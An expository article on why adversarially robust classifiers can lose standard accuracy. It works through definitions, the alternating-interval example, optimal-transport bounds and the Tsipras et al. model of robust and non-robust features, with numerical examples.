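# Data distributions in which a robust classifier must lose standard accuracy

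## What standard and robust accuracy measure, and what it means for them to conflict

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "7" to a scan of a handwritten digit. Its makers usually judge it by its standard accuracy, its accuracy on new inputs of the same kind as those it was trained on. In the early 2010s, researchers noticed that very accurate image classifiers often change their answers when someone alters a picture by an amount too small to see. They began to measure robust accuracy as well, the accuracy that remains under such changes. Training methods that raise robust accuracy tend to lower standard accuracy. Part of the reason may lie in the data itself. For certain simple probability distributions, researchers have proved that no classifier achieves both the best standard accuracy and the best robust accuracy, so neither more data nor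 more computing power would remove the conflict.

Suppose a vending machine weighs each coin and accepts it as genuine if it weighs at least 7.5 grams. Counterfeits tend to be lighter, but the weights overlap. The data distribution describes how common each weight is among the coins people insert, and what share of the coins at that weight are genuine. Now suppose an adversary can change any coin's weight by up to 0.1 grams, by filing metal off or sticking some on. This limit is the perturbation radius, written ε. The adversary knows the machine's rule and chooses the change for each coin separately, adding weight to a counterfeit just below the threshold and filing down a genuine coin just above it. The tampering does not change whether a coin is genuine.

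### The two errors

Write f for the classifier, x for an input, y for its true label, δ for the adversary's change and Pr for probability under the data distribution. Then

Standard error: SE(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Robust error: RE(f) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Standard error is the share of unmodified inputs that f labels wrongly. Robust error is the share of inputs for which the adversary has at least one allowed change that produces a wrong label. This includes every input that f already gets wrong, since the adversary can leave it unchanged. Standard and robust accuracy are each one minus the corresponding error. Many papers use "risk" for error, and "natural" and "adversarial" for standard and robust.

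The size of the change, written ‖δ‖, depends on the choice of norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For example, δ = (0.3, −0.4) has ℓ2 norm √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and ℓ∞ norm 0.4.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of a change can differ greatly when the input has many coordinates. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, then shifting every pixel by 0.1 has ℓ∞ norm 0.1 but ℓ2 norm 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel white has norm 1 under both. So an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 permits the faint change across the whole image and forbids the single white pixel, while an ℓ2 limit of 1 does the reverse.

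Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the TRADES training method, split robust error into two parts:

RE(f) = SE(f) + BE(f)

BE is the boundary error, the share of inputs that f labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary, where its answer changes. Suppose the coin machine gives the wrong verdict on 3 coins in 100, and the right verdict on another 9 that weigh within 0.1 grams of the threshold. Its standard error is 3%, its boundary error 9% and its robust error 12%. The identity follows directly from the definitions, but it separates two ways of lowering robust error, which are to make fewer mistakes on unperturbed inputs and to move the boundary to a region where few inputs lie. Sometimes moving the boundary to such a region raises standard error, and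 then standard and robust accuracy can conflict.

Both formulas hold the label y fixed while the input moves. This is clearly right for coins, but less clearly so when a small change can turn one thing into another. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) objected on those grounds in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They proposed counting a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person looking at the picture, would give the altered input the same label as the original. They proved that if the reference classifier is as accurate as the distribution allows, the trade-off disappears, because minimising any weighted sum of standard error and their version of adversarial error yields a classifier of the highest possible accuracy.

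Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes three standards for judging a classifier's answer on an altered input: the label of the original input, the classifier's answer on the original input, and the true label of the altered input. Liu warns that confusing them has led to claims that only appear to contradict each other. The theorems about conflict use the label of the original input, so Suggala's objection applies to them wherever the most probable label changes within a distance ε.

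### The best classifier for each error

The Bayes classifier labels an input x positive if η(x), the probability that the label is positive given x, is above 1/2, and negative otherwise. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) includes a proof that no classifier has a lower standard error. Someone who knows the data distribution exactly can write this rule down without any training, but it still makes mistakes on inputs where both labels occur.

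The recipe is simple because standard error is a sum of contributions, one for each x. If 60% of the coins that weigh 7.45 grams are genuine, accepting them misclassifies 40% and rejecting them misclassifies 60%. This choice doesn't affect the error on coins of any other weight.

Robust error does not separate in this way. Once the machine accepts coins of 7.45 grams, every counterfeit between 7.35 and 7.55 grams becomes an error, because the adversary can move it to 7.45. The answer at one weight affects the robust error at nearby weights, so the whole rule has to be chosen at once. The rule with the lowest robust error for a known distribution and radius is the optimal robust classifier, also known as the adversarial Bayes classifier. Its existence requires proof, and *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) gives sufficient conditions.

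When the input is a single number, one equation captures the difference. Let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the densities of positive and negative inputs, that is, how common each is near x, and suppose the rule answers "positive" to the right of a threshold a. For standard error the best threshold lies where the densities cross, p₊(a) = p₋(a). Under attack, a positive input is safe only beyond a + ε and a negative one only below a − ε. Nudging the threshold to the right therefore sacrifices positives near a + ε and rescues negatives near a − ε. At the best threshold these must balance, as Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, sets out:

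p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε)

The same threshold solves both equations if the two densities mirror each other around the point where they cross. Otherwise, the robust threshold will usually differ from the standard one.

One of Frank's examples shows how much can depend on ε. Inputs lie between −1 and 1. Positives have density (1 − x)/3 and negatives (1 + x)/6, so positives are twice as common overall and thin out towards the right. The Bayes classifier answers "positive" below 1/3. For small ε the optimal robust classifier moves that threshold to (1 + ε)/3, which is 0.4 when ε = 0.2. Once ε passes √(3/2) − 1, about 0.22, the optimal robust classifier abruptly becomes the rule that answers "positive" every time. Frank's densities give these errors:

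| Rule | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.2 | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" below 1/3 (Bayes) | 22.2% | 32.1% | 34.9% |
| "Positive" below 0.4 | 22.3% | 32.0% | 34.7% |
| Always "positive" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

At ε = 0.2, the two optimal rules differ by a tenth of a percentage point in both standard and robust error. At ε = 0.25, the most robust rule has 11 points lower standard accuracy than the rule with the best standard accuracy, and less than 2 points higher robust accuracy.

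With three classes, a classifier can likewise lower its robust error by never predicting one of them. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) considers three bell-shaped (Gaussian) classes centred at −μ, 0 and μ, with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. The middle class is the most probable label at x = 0, and the Bayes classifier predicts it on an interval around 0. A rule that never predicts the middle class has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier.

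### What counts as a conflict

Each classifier can be plotted as a point, with its standard error on one axis and its robust error on the other. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) does this for models that predict a number. The Pareto frontier is the set of points where neither error can fall without the other rising. In the table above, always answering "positive" is off the frontier at ε = 0.2, because the Bayes classifier has lower standard and robust error. At ε = 0.25 it is on the frontier, because no classifier has a lower robust error.

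The frontier is a single point if one classifier minimizes both standard and robust error. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) found this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* for linear classifiers that separate two spherical Gaussian distributions, against an adversary who can shift the whole data distribution by a limited ℓ2 distance.

A distribution can have several optimal robust classifiers with different standard errors, and there is a conflict only if every one of them has a higher standard error than the Bayes classifier. In another of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, and the label is positive with probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. For ε = 0.2, every threshold from −0.2 to 0.2 has the same robust error, 40%, but the standard error rises from 25% at zero to 30% at either end. Someone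 who picked 0.2 might blame robustness for the five-point loss in standard accuracy, even though the threshold at zero is equally robust without that loss.

The phrase "robustness conflicts with accuracy" can stand for four quite different statements.

The weakest claim about the two measures is that robust accuracy is never above standard accuracy. This is true of every classifier, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged. Even a wide gap between the two does not show that they conflict. For example, if two equally common Gaussian classes have standard deviation 1 and means −3 and 3, and ε = 2.5, a threshold at zero has a standard accuracy of 99.9% and a robust accuracy of 69.1%. According to Frank's analysis of such mixtures, no classifier does better on either measure.

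Population-level conflict means that no classifier, even one chosen with exact knowledge of the distribution, has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for some Gaussian mixtures, and they stress that it holds regardless of the training method, computing power, number of samples or family of classifiers. The loss can still be small, as the row for threshold 0.4 in the table shows.

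Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, under regularity conditions on the data, the boundary of the optimal robust classifier stays within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. This result limits the distance between the boundaries, not directly the difference in accuracy, and the constant depends on the distribution. When ε is large compared with the spacing of the classes, the bound may be too loose to be informative.

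A much stronger statement is that every accurate classifier has very low robust accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for one distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. When there are two equally common classes, a result like that implies population-level conflict. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% robust accuracy, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, so a classifier limited to 19% cannot be the most robust one.

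In practice, models trained for robustness, usually by adversarial training (fitting the model to worst-case altered inputs in place of the originals), lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that an inherent conflict in the data might be the cause, but a theorem about an invented distribution cannot settle that hypothesis about natural data. The loss can instead come only from having too few training samples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust predictor exists.

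## Opposite labels within reach of one perturbation: the alternating-interval example

Robustness and standard accuracy can conflict at the population level even with one input coordinate and deterministic labels, as Zhang and colleagues showed in the paper that introduced TRADES. In their example, inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into intervals of width ε, the perturbation radius. All inputs in the first interval are negative, all inputs in the second are positive, and so on. If ε is 0.1, there are ten intervals, five of each label, and an input of 0.13 is always positive.

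The Bayes classifier assigns each interval its correct label, so it makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs. But every input lies within ε of an interval with the opposite label, so the adversary can always change the prediction. For example, it can move 0.13 to 0.09, where the Bayes classifier predicts "negative". A constant classifier that predicts "positive" everywhere is wrong on half of the unmodified inputs, but the adversary cannot make it do worse because its prediction never changes.

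| Rule | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

These numbers already prove that standard and robust accuracy conflict. The Bayes classifier is the only rule with a standard error of 0%, apart from rules that differ from it on a set of inputs with probability zero, but a rule that ignores its input has half the Bayes classifier's robust error.

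Zhang and colleagues designed the TRADES loss, which their method minimises in training, to let a practitioner choose a point between such extremes. One term penalises wrong answers on unmodified inputs, and the other penalises answers that change within distance ε of an input. In this example, the minimiser approaches the Bayes classifier as the weight on the second term goes to zero, and the constant classifier as that weight grows without limit.

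### Why no rule has a robust error below one half

A pairing argument shows that no rule can have a robust error of 10%. We can pair any input x in a negative interval with x + ε, which lies in the next positive interval. The adversary can move either input to the midpoint, x + ε/2. If the classifier answers "positive" there, the adversary moves the negative input to the midpoint and gets a wrong answer. If it answers "negative", the adversary moves the positive input there instead. With ε = 0.1, for example, 0.03 and 0.13 share the midpoint 0.08, so the adversary can make any classifier wrong on at least one of them.

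Shifting the negative intervals by ε maps them exactly onto the positive ones, so every input belongs to exactly one pair of oppositely labeled points ε apart. Any classifier makes a robust error on at least one point in each pair, so its robust error is at least 50%.

The same pairs also give the whole Pareto frontier. Because the partners are only ε apart, the adversary can move one all the way onto the other. A classifier that labels both correctly therefore fails on both under attack. One that labels only one correctly makes one standard error and at least one robust error, and one that labels both wrongly makes two of each. In every case the standard and robust errors in a pair add up to at least two, so over the whole distribution

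SE(f) + RE(f) ≥ 100%.

Both rules in the table meet this bound exactly. So does a rule that follows the true labels on the first four intervals and predicts "positive" on the other six, with a standard error of 30% and a robust error of 70%. Along the entire frontier, each point gained in standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by one point.

### The general theorem

The midpoint argument needs partners at most 2ε apart, since the adversary can move each of them by ε. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call such oppositely labelled inputs "adversarially indistinguishable". They proved that pairs of this kind determine the lowest possible robust error for any distribution with two equally common classes. Pair positive inputs with negative inputs at most 2ε away, using each bit of probability only once, and let m be the largest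 share of the total probability that such a pairing can cover. Then

lowest possible robust error = m/2.

Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof. Both papers use optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the lowest-cost way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here, moving a positive input to a negative one costs 0 if they are at most 2ε apart and 1 otherwise, and m is one minus the lowest total cost. If ε is zero, only identical inputs can be paired at zero cost, and m/2 is the error of the Bayes classifier.

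The pairing argument proves that no classifier has a robust error below m/2. Some classifier does reach m/2, and Bhagoji and colleagues point out that, when there are finitely many inputs, all equally likely, this second fact is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. Suppose we link every two oppositely labelled inputs that are at most 2ε apart. Every classifier has a robust error on at least one end of each link. Conversely, for any set of inputs that includes at least one end of each link, some classifier has robust errors only on that set. Outside the set, inputs with opposite labels are more than 2ε apart, so the regions the adversary can reach from them do not overlap, and a classifier can answer correctly throughout each region. The König–Egerváry theorem states that the smallest such set contains exactly as many inputs as the largest collection of links with no end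 in common.

Suppose there are negative inputs at 1 and 5, positive inputs at 3 and 9, and ε = 1. The input at 3 is linked to both negatives, but it can pair with only one of them. So m is two of the four inputs, and the lowest robust error is 25%. A classifier that labels inputs positive from 7 upwards and negative below 7 achieves this error, misclassifying only the input at 3.

The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so both papers could also apply it to samples from image datasets. But it covers only robust error, and a high minimum robust error doesn't by itself mean a conflict with standard accuracy. A smaller version of the alternating example shows the difference. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, consider two equally likely inputs less than ε apart, one always negative and one always positive. As in the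 table above, the Bayes classifier has 0% standard error and 100% robust error, while a constant classifier has 50% of each.

If the two inputs are further apart, at a distance between ε and 2ε, the lowest possible robust error is still 50%, because the adversary can move either input to the midpoint. But a classifier can now answer "negative" everywhere within ε of the negative input and "positive" elsewhere. It labels both inputs correctly and is robust on the negative one, so it minimizes both standard and robust error, and the two no longer conflict. When the inputs are more than 2ε apart, a single classifier can have zero standard error and zero robust error.

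### Intervals of other widths

In the original example, the intervals are as wide as the perturbation radius. To see how much depends on that, let the intervals have any width w, and let the pattern continue indefinitely in both directions so that the ends need no special treatment.

The Bayes classifier still has no standard error. Under attack it fails on the inputs within ε of a boundary, which form a strip of width ε at each end of every interval. Once w is 2ε or less, the strips cover the whole interval. Therefore

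RE(Bayes) = min(1, 2ε/w).

The constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2 whatever the width, so it beats the Bayes classifier only if w is below 4ε.

Two pairings prove that no other rule has lower robust error than the better of these two. If w is at most 4ε, we cut each interval in the middle and pair its right half with the left half of the next interval. The partners are w/2 apart, which is at most 2ε, and the pairs cover everything, so the minimum robust error is 1/2. If w is above 4ε, we pair the strip of width 2ε to the left of each boundary with the strip of width 2ε to its right. These pairs cover 4ε out of every w, and half of that share is 2ε/w, which is the robust error of the Bayes classifier.

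| Interval width w | Robust error, Bayes classifier | Lowest possible robust error | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 100% | 50% | yes |
| 3ε | 66.7% | 50% | yes |
| 3.9ε | 51.3% | 50% | yes |
| 4ε | 50% | 50% | no |
| 10ε | 20% | 20% | no |

The 4ε threshold can be derived by taking the rule that always answers "positive" and changing its answer to "negative" on one negative interval of width w. The rule becomes robustly correct on the middle w − 2ε of that interval, but not within ε of either end, where the adversary can move inputs across the boundary. It also becomes vulnerable on a strip of width ε in each of the two neighbouring positive intervals. The change therefore lowers robust error only if w − 2ε > 2ε, or w > 4ε.

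Just below the threshold, the gain in robust accuracy is smallest relative to the loss in standard accuracy. At w = 3.9ε, the constant rule has 1.3 points more robust accuracy than the Bayes classifier but 50 points less standard accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner proved more generally that a radius slightly too large for the distribution can make the classifier with the best standard accuracy and the one with the best robust accuracy disagree on half of all inputs.

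They also proved an upper bound on the loss in standard accuracy. If a share s of the inputs lies within ε of the Bayes boundary, every optimal robust classifier has a standard error at most s above the Bayes classifier's. This holds because the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most its standard error plus s, an optimal robust classifier's robust error is no higher than that, and its standard error is no higher than its robust error. At w = 3.9ε the bound is 51.3 points, close to the actual loss of 50. The bound is much less informative when the intervals are wide.

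At w = 10ε, the Bayes classifier minimises both standard error, at 0%, and robust error, at 20%. (With only ten intervals between 0 and 1, the robust error is 18%, because the two outer ends are not boundaries between labels.) A classifier that shrinks the negative region by ε at each end of every negative interval is equally robust. It gives up robustness on an extra strip of negatives at each boundary but makes the neighbouring strip of positives safe. Its standard error is 10%, a loss that robustness does not require, as with the equally robust thresholds in Frank's example.

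Suggala and colleagues proved that, under the usual definition of robust error, there is no trade-off between standard and robust accuracy if the Bayes classifier has a margin, meaning that it almost never changes its answer within ε of an input. They tested this with two squares 2 units apart, with 70% positive labels in one and 30% in the other. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept the best possible standard error, 30%, as long as ε was at most 1, half the gap.

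Suggala and colleagues also proved that the margin is necessary, but their theorem concerns minimising standard error plus a large multiple of boundary error. Robust error corresponds to a multiple of 1, so the theorem is compatible with the result for w = 10ε, where 20% of inputs lie within ε of a boundary and one classifier still minimises both standard and robust error. In that example, the Bayes classifier is optimal for multiples up to 1, the shrunken rule between 1 and 4, and the constant rule above 4. A training objective that weights boundary error heavily can therefore sacrifice standard accuracy even on a distribution where the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error are compatible.

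### Whether a fixed radius is the right demand

When the adversary moves 0.13 to 0.09, the input lands in a region where every input is negative, so the Bayes classifier's answer of "negative" is arguably correct. Suggala and colleagues do not count this kind of change as adversarial. Pydi and Jog note that if the labels are a fixed function of the input and the adversarial error uses the true label of the altered input, the Bayes classifier has zero adversarial error at every radius.

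Others keep the original label but let the radius vary across the data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, object that no single radius suits data in which some parts are better separated than others. A large radius reduces accuracy where the classes are close, and a small one reduces robustness where they are far apart. Chowdhury and Urner illustrate the loss of robustness with four points in the plane, two negatives at (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) and two positives at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). A horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal for every radius up to 0.1, but it passes only 0.1 above the negative point on the right, whose nearest positive neighbour is 1.1 away.

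Chowdhury and Urner propose that a classifier should keep its answer constant around an input as far as the Bayes classifier does. In the alternating example with intervals of width 0.1, that means from 0.10 to 0.16 for the input 0.13. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri instead require a constant answer at all points closer to the input than to any input whose more probable label is the opposite one, which here means from 0.115 to 0.165. Under either definition, the adversary cannot reduce the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, suitably extended to places where no data occur, so the definition itself removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also proved that no classifier with the same accuracy can keep its answer constant over a strictly larger region around every input.

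Both definitions depend on the Bayes classifier, which is unknown for real data. Chowdhury and Urner therefore estimate the radius from the training set, as a fraction of the distance from each example to the nearest example with a different label. A fraction of at most one half guarantees that the requirements on the classifier never conflict. They proved that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on data expanded by these radii still approaches the lowest possible standard error, a result limited to distributions whose labels are not random. When labels are random, a large sample contains opposite labels close together even far from the Bayes boundary, so the estimated radius shrinks towards zero there. A small sample can instead miss several of the alternating intervals, which makes the estimated radii far too large.

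A later paper, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argues that the usual robust error favours overly smooth classifiers. It proposes a replacement under which the answer would vary with the input near a point, instead of staying the same throughout the neighbourhood.

The argument for a fixed radius is that it describes what an adversary can do. As Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge, practitioners typically set the radius before training, without knowing where the true boundary lies. The objection to a fixed radius holds if changing the input changes the object being classified, but not if the input is only a measurement of that object, such as a coin's weight.

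Suppose the coin machine's threshold of 7.5 grams is the Bayes boundary. An adaptive radius would require robustness of only 0.02 grams for a 7.48-gram counterfeit, and the machine's adaptive error would equal its standard error of 3%. Someone who can add 0.1 grams to any coin would still get that counterfeit accepted, and the machine's robust error would still be 12%.

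## Many weak features against one reliable feature: the model of Tsipras and colleagues

In the alternating-interval example, the adversary succeeds because the label flips within a distance of ε. Tsipras and colleagues built a distribution in which the conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from how a classifier combines evidence. One coordinate of each input predicts the label fairly well, and small changes cannot reverse it. Hundreds of other coordinates are each nearly useless, but their average predicts the label almost perfectly, and the adversary can reverse all of them at once.

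The distribution works as follows:

- The label y is +1 or −1, with probability 1/2 each.
- The first coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d coordinates has a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, written N(ηy, 1). Once the label is fixed, all coordinates are independent.

The reliability p is at least 1/2, and the paper uses 0.95 as its running example. The number η is small, on the order of 1/√d, so the two classes overlap almost completely in any single weak coordinate. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit). If ε is below 1, the adversary cannot change the sign of x₁, so Tsipras and colleagues call x₁ a robust feature and the weak coordinates non-robust features.

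### Why averaging works, and how the adversary undoes it

Suppose there are 900 weak coordinates and η = 0.1. A classifier that uses only one of them and predicts its sign is right 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the same mean, 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the label, but its standard deviation is 1/√900, or about 0.033, instead of 1. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero. Because the average is normally distributed, it has the wrong sign only 0.13% of the time, so a classifier that predicts its sign is right for 99.87% of inputs.

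The accuracy of the average depends only on η√d, the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero. If η = 3/√d, the accuracy is 99.87% for every d, even though each coordinate becomes less informative as d grows.

| Weak coordinates d | η | Accuracy of one weak coordinate | Accuracy of the average | Change that reverses the average (2η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 61.8% | 99.87% | 0.6 |
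| 900 | 0.1 | 54.0% | 99.87% | 0.2 |
| 90,000 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 99.87% | 0.02 |

The last column is the size of the adversary's change. For a positive input with η = 0.1, the adversary subtracts 0.2 from every weak coordinate. Each coordinate then has mean −0.1 and variance 1, as it would for a negative input. Averaging reduces independent noise but not a shift shared by every coordinate, so the average also moves by 0.2 and has the wrong sign for 99.87% of inputs.

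The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) use the same model with different numbers. The reliable coordinate is right 90% of the time, η is 10/√d and ε is 20/√d. The average of the weak coordinates is then almost never wrong, because its mean is ten standard deviations from zero, but the adversary needs a larger change. That change is below 1, and so cannot flip the sign of x₁, only if there are more than 400 weak coordinates.

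### The limit on every classifier

So far this concerns one rule, the average. A cleverer classifier might use both kinds of coordinate and escape the problem. Theorem 2.1 of the paper rules that out. If ε is at least 2η, then

standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

In this formula, δ is the share of unperturbed inputs that the classifier may misclassify, not the adversary's change. When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, which gives the limit mentioned earlier of 19% robust accuracy at 99% standard accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy, the limit is 76%. As standard accuracy approaches 100%, robust accuracy falls to zero.

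The proof considers a single adversary, who subtracts 2ηy from every weak coordinate and leaves x₁ unchanged, whatever the classifier. Robust accuracy is measured against the worst change within ε, so it can be no higher than accuracy against this attack.

Let G₊ be the distribution of the weak coordinates when the label is +1, and G₋ their distribution when it is −1. The attack turns G₊ into G₋ and the reverse. Four probabilities then determine how accurate a classifier is, with or without the attack. Each is its probability of answering "positive" in one situation:

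| | Weak coordinates from G₊ | Weak coordinates from G₋ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = +1 | q₊₊ | q₊₋ |
| x₁ = −1 | q₋₊ | q₋₋ |

The proof combines them into two quantities:

a = (1 − q₊₊) + q₋₋

b = (1 − q₋₊) + q₊₋

When x₁ and the weak coordinates point to the same class, the classifier predicts the other class at rate a/2. When they point to different classes, it predicts the class x₁ points to at rate b/2.

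On unmodified inputs, the weak coordinates always come from the true class. They agree with x₁ on a share p of inputs, and there the classifier is wrong if it goes against both. On the remaining 1 − p they disagree with x₁, and the classifier is wrong if it sides with x₁. Therefore

standard accuracy = 1 − [p·a + (1 − p)·b]/2.

Under the attack, the weak coordinates always come from the wrong class. If x₁ is right, the classifier has to side with x₁ to be right as well. If x₁ is wrong, everything points to the wrong class, and the classifier is right only if it goes against all of it. Therefore

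accuracy under this attack = [p·b + (1 − p)·a]/2.

The rule that always outputs x₁ has a = 0 and b = 2, so both formulas give an accuracy of p. A classifier that predicts the label perfectly from the unperturbed weak coordinates has a = b = 0, so its standard accuracy is 100% and its accuracy under attack is zero.

It remains to find the highest accuracy under attack for a given standard error δ. Siding with x₁ more often, which raises b, gains p/(1 − p) points under attack for each point of standard accuracy it costs. With p = 0.95 that is 19 points for one. Raising a is a far worse bargain, at 19 points of standard accuracy for one point under attack. The best a classifier can do is to spend its whole error allowance on b. In symbols, because p is at least 1 − p,

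[p·b + (1 − p)·a]/2 ≤ p/(1 − p) × [(1 − p)·b + p·a]/2 ≤ p/(1 − p) × δ.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including linear rules, neural networks of any size, and a rule written by someone who knows the distribution exactly. This is because, as in the pairing argument for the alternating intervals, the adversary can make inputs of one class look like inputs of the other.

The theorem also implies that no classifier can have robust accuracy above p. If a classifier's standard error is at most 1 − p, the theorem bounds its robust accuracy by p. If its standard error is larger, its standard accuracy is below p, and robust accuracy never exceeds standard accuracy. The classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ has robust accuracy p when ε < 1, so it is optimal.

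### A worked case with 900 weak coordinates

Take d = 900, η = 0.1, p = 0.95 and ε = 0.2. The Bayes classifier adds up the evidence from all the coordinates, each weighted by how strongly it favours one label:

score = ln(p/(1 − p)) × x₁ + 2η × (sum of the weak coordinates)

The classifier outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The first term is 2.94 or −2.94. The second has a mean of 18 in the direction of the true label and a standard deviation of 6, so it usually determines the output. When x₁ is right, the classifier errs only if the second term falls more than 3.49 standard deviations below its mean. When x₁ is wrong, it errs if the second term falls more than 2.51 standard deviations below. Weighting the two cases by 95% and 5% gives an error rate of 0.05%, or a standard accuracy of 99.95%.

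The attack changes the mean of the second term from 18 in the right direction to 18 in the wrong one. The classifier now usually fails even if x₁ is right, because 2.94 is too little to make up the difference. Its robust accuracy is 0.6%. (This treats an altered x₁ of 0.8 as 1. If the adversary can also weaken the first term by changing x₁, the figure is 0.4%.)

The Bayes classifier belongs to a family of rules that answer with x₁ unless the average of the weak coordinates has the opposite sign and is larger than some cutoff. Its own cutoff is 0.016. Raising the cutoff makes a rule rely more on x₁:

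| Rule | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the weak average (cutoff 0) | 99.87% | 0.1% |
| Bayes classifier (cutoff 0.016) | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Cutoff 0.072 | 99.0% | 19.0% |
| Cutoff 0.1 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Cutoff 0.128 | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| Always x₁ (no cutoff) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The rules with cutoffs of 0.072 and 0.128 reach the theorem's limits of 19% and 76%, so the bound is essentially exact at those points. It is looser for the Bayes classifier, where the bound is 1.0% and the true figure is 0.6%.

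Switching from the Bayes classifier to the rule that uses only x₁ lowers standard accuracy by 5 points and raises robust accuracy by 94 points. In the alternating-interval example, by contrast, each one-point gain in robust accuracy along the frontier comes with a one-point loss in standard accuracy.

### Which coordinates training selects

Theorem 2.1 is about what classifiers can exist, and Theorem 2.2 is about which one a training method finds. It concerns the soft-margin support vector machine (SVM), a method for training linear classifiers, which answer with the sign of a weighted sum w·x. The SVM chooses the weights w that minimise

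average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first term penalises inputs that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin, and the second penalises large weights. Tsipras and colleagues average over the whole distribution, so a shortage of training data cannot affect the result. They also choose λ so that the best weights have length 1.

The theorem assumes that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training then produces a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η. Training on the worst-case perturbation of each input instead produces a classifier with standard and robust accuracy of p, for any attack with ε below 1.

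The proof for ordinary training first shows that the best solution gives all weak coordinates equal weights. The coordinates have the same distribution, so replacing unequal weights with their average never raises the first term of the objective and always lowers the second. The weak coordinates therefore act as one feature, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and standard deviation 1 when η = 4/√d.

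The weight on this combined feature must be at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. If it were lower, the weight on x₁ would be above 0.71, because the weight vector has length 1. The average penalty on inputs where x₁ is wrong would then exceed 0.016, and since these make up at least 2.5% of all inputs, the overall penalty would exceed 0.0004. But a classifier that ignores x₁ has a penalty below 0.0004, so this solution would not be the best one. The combined feature therefore has at least as much weight as x₁, and its value is large enough to override x₁ more than 99% of the time. After a shift of 2η, it overrides x₁ just as often, but in favour of the wrong class.

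The example with 900 coordinates has η = 3/√d, slightly below what the theorem requires. Minimising the same loss numerically here gives a weight of about 0.46 on x₁ and 0.89 on the combined feature. These weights are in nearly the same proportion as the Bayes classifier's, and the resulting classifier is likewise almost perfectly accurate and almost completely fragile.

In adversarial training, the strongest ℓ∞ attack lowers the score y(w·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A positive weight wᵢ on a weak coordinate adds ηwᵢ to the score on average, but the attack removes εwᵢ. If ε is 2η, the attack removes twice what the coordinate adds, and the coordinate also adds noise, so its best weight is zero. (The paper's appendix gives the net effect as 2η − ε instead of a multiple of η − ε, but this slip does not change the conclusion.) The reliable coordinate adds (2p − 1)w₁ on average,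 which is 0.9w₁ when p = 0.95. At ε = 0.2 the attack removes only 0.2w₁, so x₁ keeps its weight. Tsipras and colleagues report a similar cutoff when they train linear classifiers on handwritten digits.

They also suggest that the model might explain why an altered input that fools one classifier often fools others. Ordinary training on this distribution produces classifiers that rely on the weak coordinates, even when they learn from separate samples, so moving every weak coordinate towards the wrong class fools them all.

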